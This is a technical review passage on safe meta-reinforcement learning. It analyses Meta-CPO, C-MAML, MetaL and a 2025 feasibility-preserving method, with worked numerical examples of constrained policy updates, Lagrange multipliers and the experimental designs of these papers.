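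The reason is the size of $H$. The policies have two hidden layers, of 32 and 16 units. For the car, with 56 inputs and two outputs, that makes about 2,400 weights, so $H$ has about 2,400², or 5.7 million, entries. Ordinary CPO never computes $H$ in full, because the conjugate gradient method only needs products of $H$ with a vector. But the modeling rules in Agrawal and colleagues' software do not allow a varying matrix in a quadratic form, so the user has to supply its matrix square root instead. With the Euclidean metric, the problem data are only $g$, $b$ and $c$, which total fewer than 5,000 numbers.

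Even 2,400 variables are a lot for this kind of software. *Efficient differentiable quadratic programming layers* (2021) classes anything above 1,000 variables as large-scale and warns that embedding Amos and Kolter's solver in a neural network can become intractable well below that. Cho and Sun say that networks with layers of 64 and 32 units are also feasible but require more computation. They attribute unstable performance on high-dimensional tasks to the limit on size.

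Euclidean distance makes the update depend on how the policy is parameterized. Suppose a policy with a single parameter $\theta$ goes left with probability $1/(1+e^{-w\theta})$, where $w$ is a fixed scale, and $\theta$ moves from 0 to 0.2. With $w=1$, the probability of going left rises from 50% to 55%, and the KL divergence is 0.005. With $w=10$, the same move raises the probability to 88% and the divergence to 0.33. A KL trust region of size 0.01 would allow the first move and shorten the second to a change in $\theta$ of about 0.03, whereas a Euclidean trust region would treat both alike because $\theta$ changes by the same amount. In a neural network, some weights affect the output far more than others, so both cases can occur within one policy.

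CPO's worst-case bound on cost assumes that the divergence is at most $\delta$, and the Euclidean constraint does not ensure this. The line search could ensure it by shortening the step, since Cho and Sun describe it as checking both cost and KL divergence. But at an excess of 0.5 in the two-parameter example, half of the solver's step removes only half of the excess. The meta-gradient is then also wrong for the shortened step, because Cho and Sun obtain its Jacobians from the optimization problem, before the line search. The solver's Jacobian implies that the adapted policy's cost does not depend on the start, but half of any difference in the start remains after the shortened step.

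Cho and Sun acknowledge that the change of metric can compromise the guaranteed improvement. To address this, they take several inner steps instead of one, which they argue makes the final adapted policy better than the starting one "under the mild assumption". This has some merit because each step begins with fresh episodes and a new estimate of the excess, so a later step can correct an earlier one that went too far. But taking more steps does not limit the KL divergence of any of them. It may improve the final policy, but it requires more episodes from the earlier policies and gives those policies no protection. With five steps, computing the meta-gradient also means multiplying five Jacobians instead of one.

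The change of metric had another consequence that the paper does not take up. With Euclidean distance and one constraint, the CPO step has a formula, so it does not require a general solver. When the constraint is active and the problem has a solution, the step is $x=(g-\nu b)/\mu$ with

$$\mu=\sqrt{\frac{\|g\|^2-(g^\top b)^2/\|b\|^2}{2\delta-c^2/\|b\|^2}},\qquad \nu=\frac{g^\top b+\mu c}{\|b\|^2}.$$

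In the two-parameter example this gives $\mu=\sqrt{1/0.99}\approx1.005$ and $\nu\approx0.90$, as before. The formula uses only a few dot products, and standard software for training neural networks can differentiate it for a network of any ordinary size. The simplification was needed to use cvxpylayers, but it also removed most of the need for cvxpylayers. A general solver is still useful when there are several constraints, because the number of combinations of active and slack constraints grows quickly.

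The solvers have improved since. The 2019 version of cvxpylayers computed derivatives on the CPU, so a network trained on a GPU had to move data back and forth at every iteration. *Differentiating Through a Quadratic Cone Program* (Healey, Nobel and Boyd, 2025) describes this as a long-standing limitation and provides software that differentiates on the GPU. On a large test problem, the software cut the time for an iteration of gradient descent from 96.86 to 44.20 seconds. Part of the gain comes from handling quadratic objectives directly, which would not help with CPO, where the quadratic part is a constraint. Version 1.0 of cvxpylayers can keep the data on the GPU and return the Lagrange multipliers along with the solution.

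These advances ease the limit on network size, but the size of a full $H$ still grows with the square of the number of weights. In 2025, Xu and Zhu instead used a closed-form inner update, and they report training up to 70% faster in comparisons that included Meta-CPO.

### Tests outside the training ranges

Cho and Sun built three environments with the Safety Gymnasium library. A robot can drive through the walls and hazards in them but incurs a cost for doing so. Car-Circle-Hazard is the circling-car course described at the start. In Point-Circle, a simpler robot earns reward for running in a circle and must stay between two walls. In Point-Button, the same robot must touch the one active button while avoiding the other buttons and the hazards.

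Each training round used five tasks and five inner steps per task, or 25 inner CPO steps for every outer step. The tasks differed in parameters drawn at random from fixed ranges, and the test used different ranges.

| Environment | Parameter | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Circle | radius of the circle | 1.0–1.5 | 2.0–2.5 |
| Point-Circle | wall distance, as a share of the radius | 0.65–0.75 | 0.55–0.65 |
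| Point-Button | number of buttons, and of hazards | 3–6 | 6–10 |
| Point-Button | range in which objects appear | 1.75–2.0 | 2.5–3.0 |

The test courses are new and also harder than the training courses. In Point-Circle, for example, the walls cut off more of the circle. On the project's web page, Cho and Sun claim safety only for new tasks that are "still in-distributional", meaning drawn from the same distribution as the training tasks. None of the test tasks come from that distribution, so success on them is stronger evidence than the claim requires.

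The baselines were Meta-TRPO, CPO and TRPO. With Meta-CPO, they cover every combination of using or omitting a cost constraint and meta-learning, which is a sensible design for a first test. TRPO far exceeded the cost limit, and CPO was unstable in testing. Both meta-learning methods did better than the other two in training and testing, but only Meta-CPO learned quickly while keeping costs below the limit.

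The methods differed most in Car-Circle-Hazard, where the cost limit also fell from 10 to 5. Cho and Sun report that Meta-CPO brought cost under the new limit after adapting, while all the other methods were unstable or failed. The inner loop can easily account for a new limit, because the limit enters each CPO step through the excess $c$. But the meta-policy it starts from was trained under the old limit. If training leaves that policy near a cost of 10, as the two-parameter example suggests, the first test episodes exceed the new limit by about 5, even before the extra hazards add to the cost.

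The paper shows costs only as learning curves, without a table of values, so the curves show which methods ended below the limit more reliably than how far below. Each curve is the average of three random seeds, with a band of one standard error. With three seeds and normally distributed results, this band contains the true mean only about 58% of the time, and a 95% interval would be more than four times as wide. When an average curve is just under the limit, the true mean may therefore be above it, and the policy may have exceeded the limit in individual seeds or tasks.

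The training curves in *Meta-Constrained Policy Optimization (Meta-CPO) for Safe and Fast Adaptation for Nonstationary Domains* (Cho and Sun) are weaker evidence of adaptation than the test curves. The instructions for the code describe three versions of each environment: one with a fixed course for evaluating training performance, one that randomizes the course, and one that generates the test courses.

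Two further comparisons would have shown where the improvement comes from. In one, the CPO inner loop would start from the meta-policy that Meta-TRPO learned. If it did as well as Meta-CPO, the cost constraint in the outer loop would contribute little. The other would replace every Jacobian with the identity matrix, as first-order MAML does, which would remove the need to differentiate the CPO step. The published experiments include neither comparison, so they give good reason to combine meta-learning with CPO but little evidence that the derivative of the constrained step, the paper's main technical contribution, is worth computing.

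## Lagrange multipliers in the inner and outer loops, 2024

Meta-CPO differentiates a constrained optimization problem at every inner step, which in practice kept its networks small. In June 2024, Daaboul and colleagues proposed C-MAML, a constrained version of MAML that avoids this differentiation. It limits cost with Lagrange multipliers and trains the meta-policy with first-order meta-gradients. Its outer loop also limits the cost of the meta-policy itself, which Meta-CPO's outer constraint does not cover.

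### One multiplier per task and two for the outer loop

The inner loop uses TRPO-Lagrangian, a trust-region update with a price on cost. In task $i$, each update starts from the current policy $\pi$ and solves

$$\max_{\pi'}\;\hat J_i(\pi')-\lambda_i\big(\hat J_{C,i}(\pi')-d\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \bar D_{KL}(\pi'\|\pi)\le\delta.$$

Here $\hat J_i$ and $\hat J_{C,i}$ are the surrogates for return and cost. Each task has its own multiplier $\lambda_i$, which rises while the cost of that task's policy exceeds the limit. Two tasks that start from the same meta-policy can therefore end up with different multipliers.

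The outer loop has two constraints and a multiplier for each. One multiplier, $\lambda_{\text{adapt}}$, is the price on the adapted policies' cost. The other, $\lambda_{\text{start}}$, is the price on what the meta-policy costs before it adapts:

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_i\Big[J_i(\theta_i')-\lambda_{\text{adapt}}\big(J_{C,i}(\theta_i')-d\big)-\lambda_{\text{start}}\big(J_{C,i}(\theta)-d\big)\Big].$$

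One round of training goes as follows.

1. Draw a batch of tasks and give each one a copy of the meta-policy and of a shared cost critic, a network that predicts the cost still to come from a given state.
2. In each task, run the current policy, update it with TRPO-Lagrangian and update the critics. Repeat this for a fixed number of steps.
3. Compute each task's outer gradient, for both the policy and the cost critic.
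4. Average these gradients over the tasks and update the meta-policy and the shared critic.
5. Raise each outer multiplier if its average cost is above the limit, and lower it otherwise.

(The appendix prints the derivatives for the two outer multipliers with opposite signs. One of them must be a slip, because under a common update rule one price would fall while its policies were over the limit.)

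With five inner steps, the outer constraints apply to the first and last of the six policies. Only the task's own multiplier acts on the four in between. Daaboul and colleagues say the resulting initial policy complies with all the constraints in training, but both constraints in their objective limit only an average over tasks. They give no theorem for C-MAML and support it only with experiments.

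The start constraint can conflict with learning. In the earlier example of a car at a fork, every meta-policy that drives on has an average cost of 5, above the limit of 4.5, so $\lambda_{\text{start}}$ rises at every outer update. Suppose the car can also stop before the fork at no cost. It can then meet the limit by stopping in a tenth of its episodes. With a limit of 0.5, it has to stop in nine tenths of them, and only 2 episodes in a batch of 20 show which side the hazard is on. The meta-policy is feasible on average, but the inner loop has very little data to adapt from.

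### Safety information in the second derivatives

The first-order gradient of the outer objective is

$$\nabla_\theta L\approx\mathbb{E}_i\big[\nabla J_i(\theta_i')-\lambda_{\text{adapt}}\nabla J_{C,i}(\theta_i')\big]-\lambda_{\text{start}}\,\mathbb{E}_i\big[\nabla J_{C,i}(\theta)\big].$$

The approximation affects only the terms for the adapted policies. The last term is an ordinary policy gradient, because no inner loop comes between $\theta$ and the meta-policy's cost.

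To see what the approximation discards, take an inner loop that makes one plain gradient step of size $\alpha$ on return minus priced cost. The derivative of the adapted parameters with respect to the starting ones is

$$\frac{d\theta_i'}{d\theta}=I+\alpha\big(\nabla^2J_i(\theta)-\lambda_i\nabla^2J_{C,i}(\theta)\big),$$

and first-order MAML replaces all of this with $I$. The second derivatives of cost describe how strongly the inner loop corrects a start that is too costly. They enter with a factor of $\lambda_i$, so the error from dropping them grows with the price on cost.

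Suppose a policy has one parameter, its return is $\theta$ and its cost is $5\theta^2$. The cost limit is 5, $\alpha=0.05$ and $\lambda_i=1$. A start at $\theta=1.5$ has a cost of 11.25. The inner step moves it to

$$\theta'=1.5+0.05\,(1-15)=0.8,$$

where the cost is 3.2. Raising the start by a small amount raises $\theta'$ by only half as much, because a costlier start also leads to a larger correction. The true derivative of the adapted cost with respect to the start is therefore 4, but the first-order estimate is 8. After three such steps, the start's influence shrinks to an eighth, and the first-order estimate is eight times too large. With $\lambda_i=3$, a single step overshoots so far that a higher start leads to a lower $\theta'$, and the estimate has the wrong sign.

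Daaboul and colleagues introduce the start constraint to make up for this lost information, but it doesn't restore it. In the example, the constraint leaves the gradient of the adapted cost at 8, where it should be 4. It is still useful, because the adapted policy is below the limit and $\lambda_{\text{adapt}}$ therefore falls towards zero. After that, only $\lambda_{\text{start}}$ penalizes a start with a cost of 11.25. Even an exact meta-gradient would not penalize it, so the constraint would be worth having in full MAML as well.

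The first-order approach has a practical advantage over Meta-CPO's because its outer loop never differentiates the inner update. Any constrained algorithm can therefore serve as the inner loop, including one that branches, searches or calls an external solver. Daaboul and colleagues also ran C-MAML with constrained policy optimization (CPO) instead of TRPO-Lagrangian.

### A cost critic for all tasks

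The shared critic estimates $V_C(s)$, the expected total cost of running the meta-policy from state $s$. It learns from the meta-policy's episodes in many tasks, and C-MAML uses its predictions in the start constraint. C-MAML adapts a copy of this critic in each task, then updates the original in the outer loop. The reward critic, by contrast, starts from random weights in every task.

A critic that receives only the state cannot predict different costs for the same state in different tasks. Suppose touching a counter has a cost of 10 in one kitchen and 0 in another, and the robot's observations are the same in both. If the two kitchens are equally common, the critic will learn to predict about 5, which is wrong in each. Daaboul and colleagues therefore use one cost function and one limit for all tasks, instead of the separate ones in their general formulation. They argue that some constraints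 apply to everything a robot does, such as not twisting its joints too far. This is convincing for damage to the robot itself, but less so for damage to its surroundings, which may matter more in a hospital than in a warehouse.

Tasks can share a cost function even when their hazards are in different places, provided the robot can sense them. The robot in the experiments carries lidar, a sensor that measures distances to nearby objects, so the critic can associate a close hazard with a high expected cost anywhere on the course.

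The printed formula for the critic's part of the gradient has a problem. It multiplies the log-probability of each action by $V_C(s)$, which is the same for every action in a state. If the usual policy gradient is the intended reading, the terms cancel on average, because action probabilities always add up to 1:

$$\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,V_C(s)=V_C(s)\,\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=0.$$

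To discourage costly actions, a gradient needs a weight that differs between actions. The critic can supply this weight through the cost advantage, estimated for a recorded transition from $s$ to $s'$ as $C(s,a,s')+\gamma V_C(s')-V_C(s)$. The implementation presumably uses something similar, since Daaboul and colleagues describe the term as making low-cost actions more likely.

In C-MAML, the critic influences the meta-policy during training but cannot block actions at test time, so the robot can still take an action that the critic would rate as dangerous. In Li and colleagues' 2026 method, when the safety critic rates the task policy's proposed action as unsafe at test time, the action of a separate safety policy replaces it.

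### The first few updates of a multiplier

A multiplier that starts at zero has to grow before it affects the policy. Take a task with a cost limit of 5, a policy whose cost stays at 15, and a multiplier step size of 0.05. The multiplier rises by $0.05\times(15-5)=0.5$ after each batch of episodes. If the policy update comes before the multiplier update, the successive policy updates use these prices:

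| Policy update | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price on cost | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

The first update does not account for cost. If the task needs a multiplier of 4, reaching it takes eight updates, but an inner loop of five steps ends before then. With 20 episodes per batch, the robot will run 160 episodes over those eight updates and incur 1,600 more units of cost than the limit allows. The real delay is probably longer, because a multiplier of 1 or 2 already lowers the cost somewhat, and a smaller excess makes the multiplier rise more slowly.

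A step size of 0.4 would bring the multiplier to 4 after one batch, but it would also amplify noise. The standard error of 1.8 from the earlier 20-episode example would produce an error of about 0.7 in the multiplier, compared with 0.09 with the small step size.

According to the guidance on settings in *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a benchmark and library for safe reinforcement learning, a low initial multiplier delays the discovery of safe policies. An augmented Lagrangian reacts sooner because it also subtracts a quadratic penalty, $\tfrac{\rho}{2}x^2$, from the objective, where $x$ is the excess of cost over the limit. This makes the effective multiplier $\lambda+\rho x$. With $\rho=0.4$, an excess of 10 and $\lambda=0$, the effective multiplier is already 4 at the first update, and the added term $\rho x$ disappears as the excess does. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise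 Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this approach to stabilize a network that learns a separate multiplier for every state.

C-MAML instead changes the multiplier's starting value. Its pseudocode contains no multipliers, but Daaboul and colleagues include a diagram in which each task's $\lambda_i$ starts at the outer loop's $\lambda_{\text{adapt}}$, so the starting multiplier is learned, like the starting policy. They give no numerical value for $\lambda_{\text{adapt}}$.

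Learning the initial multiplier could fix the blind first update. If every task needs a multiplier between 3.5 and 4.5, starting at 4 is close enough for all of them. But this can't lower the cost of the first batch of episodes, because a multiplier affects the policy only through updates. In the example, those 20 episodes have an average cost of 15 whatever the multiplier is.

A single starting multiplier also works poorly when tasks need very different multipliers. Suppose one task needs 7 and another needs 1, and both start at 4. If the first task's cost stays 10 above the limit, its multiplier takes six updates to reach 7. The second task's first policy update is needlessly cautious. Since cost cannot be negative, a policy can be at most 5 below the limit, so the second task's multiplier falls by at most 0.25 per update and needs at least twelve updates to reach 1.

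$\lambda_{\text{adapt}}$ may also not be the right starting value. According to the formula in the appendix, it responds only to the cost of the final, adapted policies. If the inner loop brings cost under the limit by its last step, $\lambda_{\text{adapt}}$ can fall to zero, and cost will again have no effect on the early updates in a new task. The diagram suggests another rule, in which $\lambda_{\text{adapt}}$ changes according to how the task multipliers change during adaptation. That rule seems better suited to setting a starting value, because the task multipliers also respond to the cost of the earlier policies.

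### Learning how fast the multiplier moves

The idea of tuning a multiplier with meta-gradients predates C-MAML. Calian, Mankowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Balancing Constraints and Rewards with Meta-Gradient D4PG*, used them to adjust the multiplier's learning rate while an agent trained on a single task. Their method, MetaL, starts the multiplier at zero and updates it by

$$\lambda'=\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,e^{\kappa}\,(J_C(\pi)-d)\big),$$

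where $\eta$ is a fixed step size and $\kappa$ is the learned part. The exponential keeps the rate positive. MetaL then trains a critic to predict total reward minus $\lambda'$ times cost, using one part of a batch of stored experience. It measures the critic's squared error on the rest of the batch and changes $\kappa$ in the direction that reduces this error.

This outer loss is meant to make the critic accurate, but a policy with an accurate critic can still exceed the cost limit. Calian and colleagues also tried replacing it with the policy's own loss, which gave the worst results, and with a combination of the two, which did no better than the critic's loss alone.

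The MetaL experiments used four simulated systems (a pole on a cart, a two-legged walker, a quadruped and a humanoid), with 20,000 training episodes per task and eight random seeds. In some settings the agent could meet the cost limit while solving the task, and in others it could not. When the limit was attainable, the multiplier's learning rate rose early in training, while violations were large, and fell once the cost was near the limit. When it was not, the learning rate dropped almost to zero and the multiplier stopped moving. The derivative of $\lambda'$ with respect to $\kappa$ is $\eta e^\kappa(J_C(\pi)-d)$, so a very small learning rate also makes the gradient that could raise it very small, which helps explain why it stayed near zero.

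The table gives averages over all systems and settings, with a maximum return of 1,000.

| Method | Return | Excess over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 928 | 0.49 |
| MetaL | 921 | 0.24 |
| Fixed price of 0.1 | 907 | 0.27 |
| Fixed price of 1 | 684 | 0.17 |
| Fixed price of 10 | 385 | 0.18 |
| Ordinary multiplier | 648 | 0.17 |

MetaL cut the excess roughly in half with almost no loss of return, but the ordinary multiplier exceeded the limits by less. Calian and colleagues ranked the methods by return minus 1,000 times the excess. MetaL scored highest with 678, followed by a fixed multiplier of 0.1 with 641 and the ordinary multiplier with 479. The ordinary multiplier would beat MetaL if the weight on the excess were above roughly 4,000.

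MetaL was designed for soft constraints, such as a target for energy use, where a violation is undesirable but not catastrophic. Freezing the multiplier when such a limit cannot be met is sensible, because otherwise the multiplier keeps rising and the return collapses. If the limit were on collisions, freezing the multiplier would let the agent continue the task while violating the constraint.

MetaL had 20,000 episodes to tune the learning rate, but five inner steps of 20 episodes provide only 100. A meta-learner would therefore have to learn the rate across tasks, much as Khattar and colleagues' outer loop learns a step size for its policy updates. In the example with a multiplier of 4, a learned rate of 0.4 would remove most of the delay, but the first policy update would still use the starting value.

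*Meta SAC-Lag* (Honari, Soufi Enayati and colleagues, 2024) updates the multiplier by its usual rule and uses meta-gradients to adjust both the safety threshold and the amount of exploration. Learning the threshold saves the designer from searching for a workable one by hand, but it also means that satisfying the threshold does not guarantee any level of safety chosen in advance. Honari and colleagues tested the method in five simulated environments and trained a real robot arm to pour coffee into a cup, where a spill or a collision counted as a violation.

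### Experiments with a point robot

Daaboul and colleagues tested C-MAML on navigation tasks in which a simulated point robot must reach a green goal region without hitting obstacles. The positions of the robot, goal and obstacles change from task to task, but the number of obstacles doesn't. The easier environment has nine hazards and one vase. The harder one has ten of each, and in most layouts several obstacles block the direct path to the goal.

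The harder environment has 106 tasks. Each is a layout that the simulator generates from a random seed between 0 and 300, and the researchers kept only the seeds that place the goal within a 140-degree arc. The easier environment has 107 tasks. Training drew its tasks from these sets, and the reported averages cover every task in them, so the results concern adaptation to layouts from the training set. They are weaker evidence of generalization than Cho and Sun's tests, which used courses outside the training ranges.

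The main experiment compared four starting policies in the harder environment, with a cost limit of 5 and ten TRPO-Lagrangian updates per task.

| Starting policy | Speed of adaptation | Cost during adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Random | slower than C-MAML | not the main problem here |
| Pretrained with TRPO-Lagrangian | faster than C-MAML | higher than C-MAML |
| MAML without a constraint | faster than C-MAML | higher than C-MAML |
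| C-MAML | faster than random | close to the limit |

C-MAML thus adapted somewhat more slowly but kept costs down. Daaboul and colleagues attribute the higher costs of the two faster initializations to a lack of safety considerations. That explanation fits unconstrained MAML, but the pretrained policy was also trained under a cost constraint. The initial multiplier may matter as much as the initial policy parameters, since C-MAML gives each task a learned starting value for the multiplier. Starting all four policies with the same multiplier would separate the two effects.

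With CPO as the inner loop and a cost limit of 10, the pattern was similar, and C-MAML stayed within the limit. This supports the claim that the framework works with different constrained algorithms, but it doesn't show which inner loop is safer, because the limits were different.

Another experiment compared C-MAML with a version that fixed $\lambda_{\text{start}}$ at zero and so did not need the shared critic. The full version kept costs steadier during training. During adaptation, both versions sometimes exceeded the limit of 5, but the full version stayed within it more consistently. The comparison supports the start constraint but gives little evidence about the critic, because it removes both at once. An algorithm could enforce the start constraint without a critic by averaging the cost of the first batch in each task, which the meta-policy has to collect anyway. The critic is worth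 including only if it outperforms this simpler estimate.

In the easier environment, where the cost limit was 0.75, the C-MAML policy adapted notably faster than the random and pretrained policies, and the pretrained policy stopped improving after its first update. But C-MAML's average cost took ten updates to fall to the limit, so the meta-policy started above it, which the start constraint was supposed to prevent.

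## Requiring a safe policy at every adaptation step, 2025

C-MAML's outer loop constrains only the first and last policies that run in a new task, and only on average. Xu and Zhu's method, presented at NeurIPS in December 2025, aims to keep every policy feasible in every task, from the meta-policy to the last adapted one. Its inner loop uses an update that turns a feasible policy into another feasible policy with at least as much reward. Its outer loop searches for a meta-policy that is feasible in every task, so that the first update starts from a safe policy.

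### An update with room for its own error

Before settling on constrained policy optimization (CPO), Achiam and colleagues considered an update that allows in full for the error in the surrogate cost, but they rejected it as too cautious. Xu and Zhu's update also allows for this error in full. Its allowance is proportional to the KL divergence, so for small steps it is much smaller than one proportional to the square root of the divergence.

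The allowance comes from the error of the surrogate, which is

$$J_C(\pi')-\hat J_C(\pi')=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s\big(\rho^{\pi'}(s)-\rho^{\pi}(s)\big)\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi'}\big[A_C^\pi(s,a)\big].$$

The old policy's average cost advantage is zero in every state. The new policy's average can therefore differ from zero by at most $2A_C^{\max}D_{TV}(\pi'\|\pi)[s]$, where $A_C^{\max}$ is the largest cost advantage of any action. So both factors in the sum are small when the policies are close. With the earlier bound on the shift in visited states, the error is at most

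$$\frac{4\gamma A_C^{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho^\pi}[D_{TV}]\,\max_s D_{TV}\;\le\;k_C\,\bar D_{KL}(\pi'\|\pi),\qquad k_C=\frac{2\gamma\beta A_C^{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The last step uses Pinsker's inequality and a constant $\beta$ that allows for uneven changes across states. $\beta=1$ is enough if the policy changes equally in every state, but $\beta$ may need to be about 50 if the policy changes most in a state that accounts for one in 10,000 visits. The same argument for return gives a penalty $k_R$, with the largest reward advantage in place of $A_C^{\max}$. Both penalties have the same form as the constants in Xu and Zhu's theorem.

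For a single cost, the adaptation step from $\pi$ then solves

$$\max_{\pi'}\;\hat J(\pi')-k_R\bar D_{KL}(\pi'\|\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\hat J_C(\pi')+k_C\bar D_{KL}(\pi'\|\pi)\le d.$$

If $\pi$ is feasible, this problem always has a solution, because keeping $\pi$ satisfies the constraint: the divergence is zero and the surrogate cost is the true cost. The solution $\pi'$ is feasible because its true cost is at most the left-hand side of the constraint. Its return is no lower than before, because

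$$J(\pi')\ge\hat J(\pi')-k_R\bar D_{KL}(\pi'\|\pi)\ge\hat J(\pi)=J(\pi).$$

The first inequality is the error bound for return, and the second holds because $\pi'$ solves the problem and $\pi$ was one of the candidates. The new policy is also feasible, so the next update can start from it, and the same argument applies to any number of updates. If the values are exact and the starting policy is feasible, this update never needs CPO's recovery step.

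### The new policy in closed form

CPO solves for a change in thousands of network parameters, whereas Xu and Zhu solve for the action probabilities directly. With a multiplier $\lambda\ge0$ on the constraint, the problem separates into one small problem per state:

$$\max_{\pi'(\cdot\mid s)}\;\sum_a\pi'(a\mid s)\,\frac{A(s,a)-\lambda A_C(s,a)}{1-\gamma}-(k_R+\lambda k_C)\,D_{KL}(\pi'\|\pi)[s].$$

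Setting the derivative with respect to each probability to the same constant, so that the probabilities still add up to 1, gives

$$\pi'(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{A(s,a)-\lambda A_C(s,a)}{\eta}\Big),\qquad\eta=(1-\gamma)(k_R+\lambda k_C).$$

An action becomes more likely if its reward advantage exceeds $\lambda$ times its cost advantage. A larger $\eta$ makes the change smaller, and since $\eta$ contains $\lambda k_C$, a large $\lambda$ also makes the update smaller.

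Only $\lambda$ remains unknown. It minimizes the dual function, a convex function of one variable, or of as many variables as there are costs:

$$(k_R+\lambda k_C)\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho^\pi}\Big[\log\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,e^{(A(s,a)-\lambda A_C(s,a))/\eta}\Big]+\lambda\big(d-J_C(\pi)\big).$$

A computer can find the minimum quickly by trying values of $\lambda$ on the episodes it already has, so the weight on cost is correct for the first update if the estimates are accurate. This is the main difference from C-MAML, whose multipliers change only once per batch of new episodes.

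This example uses the earlier choice between action A, with reward 1 and cost 1, and action B, with reward 0 and cost 0, and a cost limit of 0.5. For illustration, both penalties are 1, there is no discounting, and the starting policy picks A 30% of the time.

| Update | Probability of A | Multiplier used |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.300 | – |
| 1 | 0.450 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.496 | 0.69 |
| 3 | just under 0.500 | 0.97 |

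The policy approaches the limit from below, and the multiplier approaches its optimal value of 1. From the same start, the Lagrangian method with a step size of 0.2 would reach 0.5 after one update and 0.7 after two.

The theory requires penalties much larger than 1 when the horizon is long. Suppose a policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, one with a reward advantage of 1 and the other of −1, and cost has no effect. With $\beta=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, $k_R$ is 19,800, and one update raises the probability of the better action from 50% to 50.25%. Fifteen updates raise it to about 54% if the difference between the actions stays the same. With $\gamma=0.9$, one update raises it to 52.8% and fifteen raise it to 84%. Achiam and colleagues' objection therefore still applies to long tasks. Xu and Zhu's guarantee requires a properly selected penalty, so their proof does not cover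 a program that uses a smaller one to learn faster.

The closed form is also hard to use on robots. With four possible actions, normalizing the probabilities takes a sum of four terms. Joint torques are continuous, so the sum becomes an integral, and the exponential of a learned advantage function is generally not one of the simple distributions that control policies use. After several updates, the exponent contains the advantages of every earlier policy. A program must either store all the advantage estimates or fit a new network to the result, and fitting adds an error that the proof does not cover.

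### A meta-gradient without second derivatives

The update builds on an unconstrained method that the same two researchers, Xu and Zhu, published in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Universal Policy Adaptation* (2024). They criticized MAML for using each batch of episodes for only one gradient step. Their method instead uses a single batch to maximize a surrogate of the return, with a penalty on distance from the meta-policy. It reduces to proximal policy optimization, the natural policy gradient or MAML's own step, depending on the distance measure and how closely the surrogate is approximated. It uses the same number of episodes as one MAML step, which matters when episodes are harder to obtain than computation.

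In 2024 the outer loop found the meta-gradient by implicit differentiation, much as Rajeswaran and colleagues had for MAML. The 2025 method no longer needs this. Write the meta-policy as $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\propto e^{f_\theta(s,a)}$, where $f_\theta$ is the output of a neural network. The adapted policy in task $i$ then has the score

$$f_i'(s,a)=f_\theta(s,a)+\frac{A_i(s,a)-\lambda_iA_{C,i}(s,a)}{\eta_i},$$

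and the gradient of its return is

$$\nabla_\theta J_i(\pi_i')=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_i'}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^tA_i^{\pi_i'}(s_t,a_t)\,\nabla_\theta f_i'(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

MAML's inner step adds a gradient, $\alpha\nabla J_i(\theta)$, to the parameters, so differentiating the step produces a Hessian. The closed-form step instead adds advantages to the scores. Advantages are values of the meta-policy, not derivatives, so differentiating them once gives only first derivatives. Xu and Zhu therefore call their outer loop Hessian-free. It also avoids inverting a matrix and, unlike Meta-CPO's outer loop, differentiating through a solver.

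A correct meta-gradient must still include how the starting policy affects the multiplier. In the two-action example, raising the starting probability of A from 0.30 to 0.31 uses up some of the safety margin and raises $\lambda$, so the adapted probability rises by only about 0.004. Treating $\lambda$ as a constant would give a rise of 0.012, nearly three times the correct value. Differentiating the active constraint gives the missing term with little extra computation, because each constraint adds only one equation.

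### A meta-policy that is feasible in every task

Everything so far depends on a feasible start. Xu and Zhu therefore constrain the meta-policy directly:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_i\big[J_i(\pi_i')\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{C,i}(\pi_\theta)\le d+\delta\;\text{ for every task }i.$$

For strict safety, the relaxation $\delta$ is zero. The objective is the return after adaptation, as in MAML. The safety constraint must hold for each task separately, unlike the constraints in Meta-CPO and C-MAML. It applies only to the meta-policy, because the inner update keeps the adapted policies feasible if the meta-policy is feasible.

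A distribution may contain infinitely many tasks, so an outer loop cannot track a separate multiplier for each. In Ni and Kamgarpour's description, each iteration computes the gradient for the task in which the current policy violates the constraint most. In the earlier example with costs of 4 and 16, following this gradient lowers the cost of 16, whereas a limit on the average would not require lowering it. Once another task has the largest violation, the procedure uses that task's gradient instead.

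Lowering the cost in one task can raise it in another. At the earlier fork, where hitting the hazard costs 10, a car that goes left with probability $p$ has an expected cost of $10p$ in one task and $10(1-p)$ in the other. If the limit is 6 and $p$ starts at 0.7, the procedure reduces $p$ to below 0.6, which brings both tasks within the limit. If the limit is 4.5, the first task requires $p\le0.45$ and the second requires $p\ge0.55$. No single policy satisfies both, even though each task on its own has a policy that incurs no cost, so the worst-task gradient keeps pushing $p$ back and forth around 0.5.

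Xu and Zhu's guarantee needs an assumption that excludes such cases. Ni and Kamgarpour, who adopt it from them, call it the simultaneous Slater condition: there must be a single policy $\pi$ and a positive safety margin $\xi$ such that

$$J_{C,i}(\pi)\le d-\xi\quad\text{for every task }i.$$

The ordinary Slater condition requires such a policy for each task, but the policy can differ between tasks. At a limit of 5, the fork still fails the stronger condition because $p=0.5$ meets both constraints only with equality. At a limit of 6, it satisfies the condition with $\xi=1$.

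How demanding the condition is depends heavily on what the agent can observe and do. A policy can react to its observations, so if the car's sensors show the hazard before the fork, one policy can avoid it in both tasks. Ni and Kamgarpour's example is a driving policy that avoids all collisions in every task. The condition also holds if the agent can always stop without incurring any cost, which is often true of a delivery robot but not of an aircraft in flight. But a meta-policy that mostly stops learns little about which task it is in. The objective rewards gathering useful data, through the return of the adapted policies, but the constraint does not require it.

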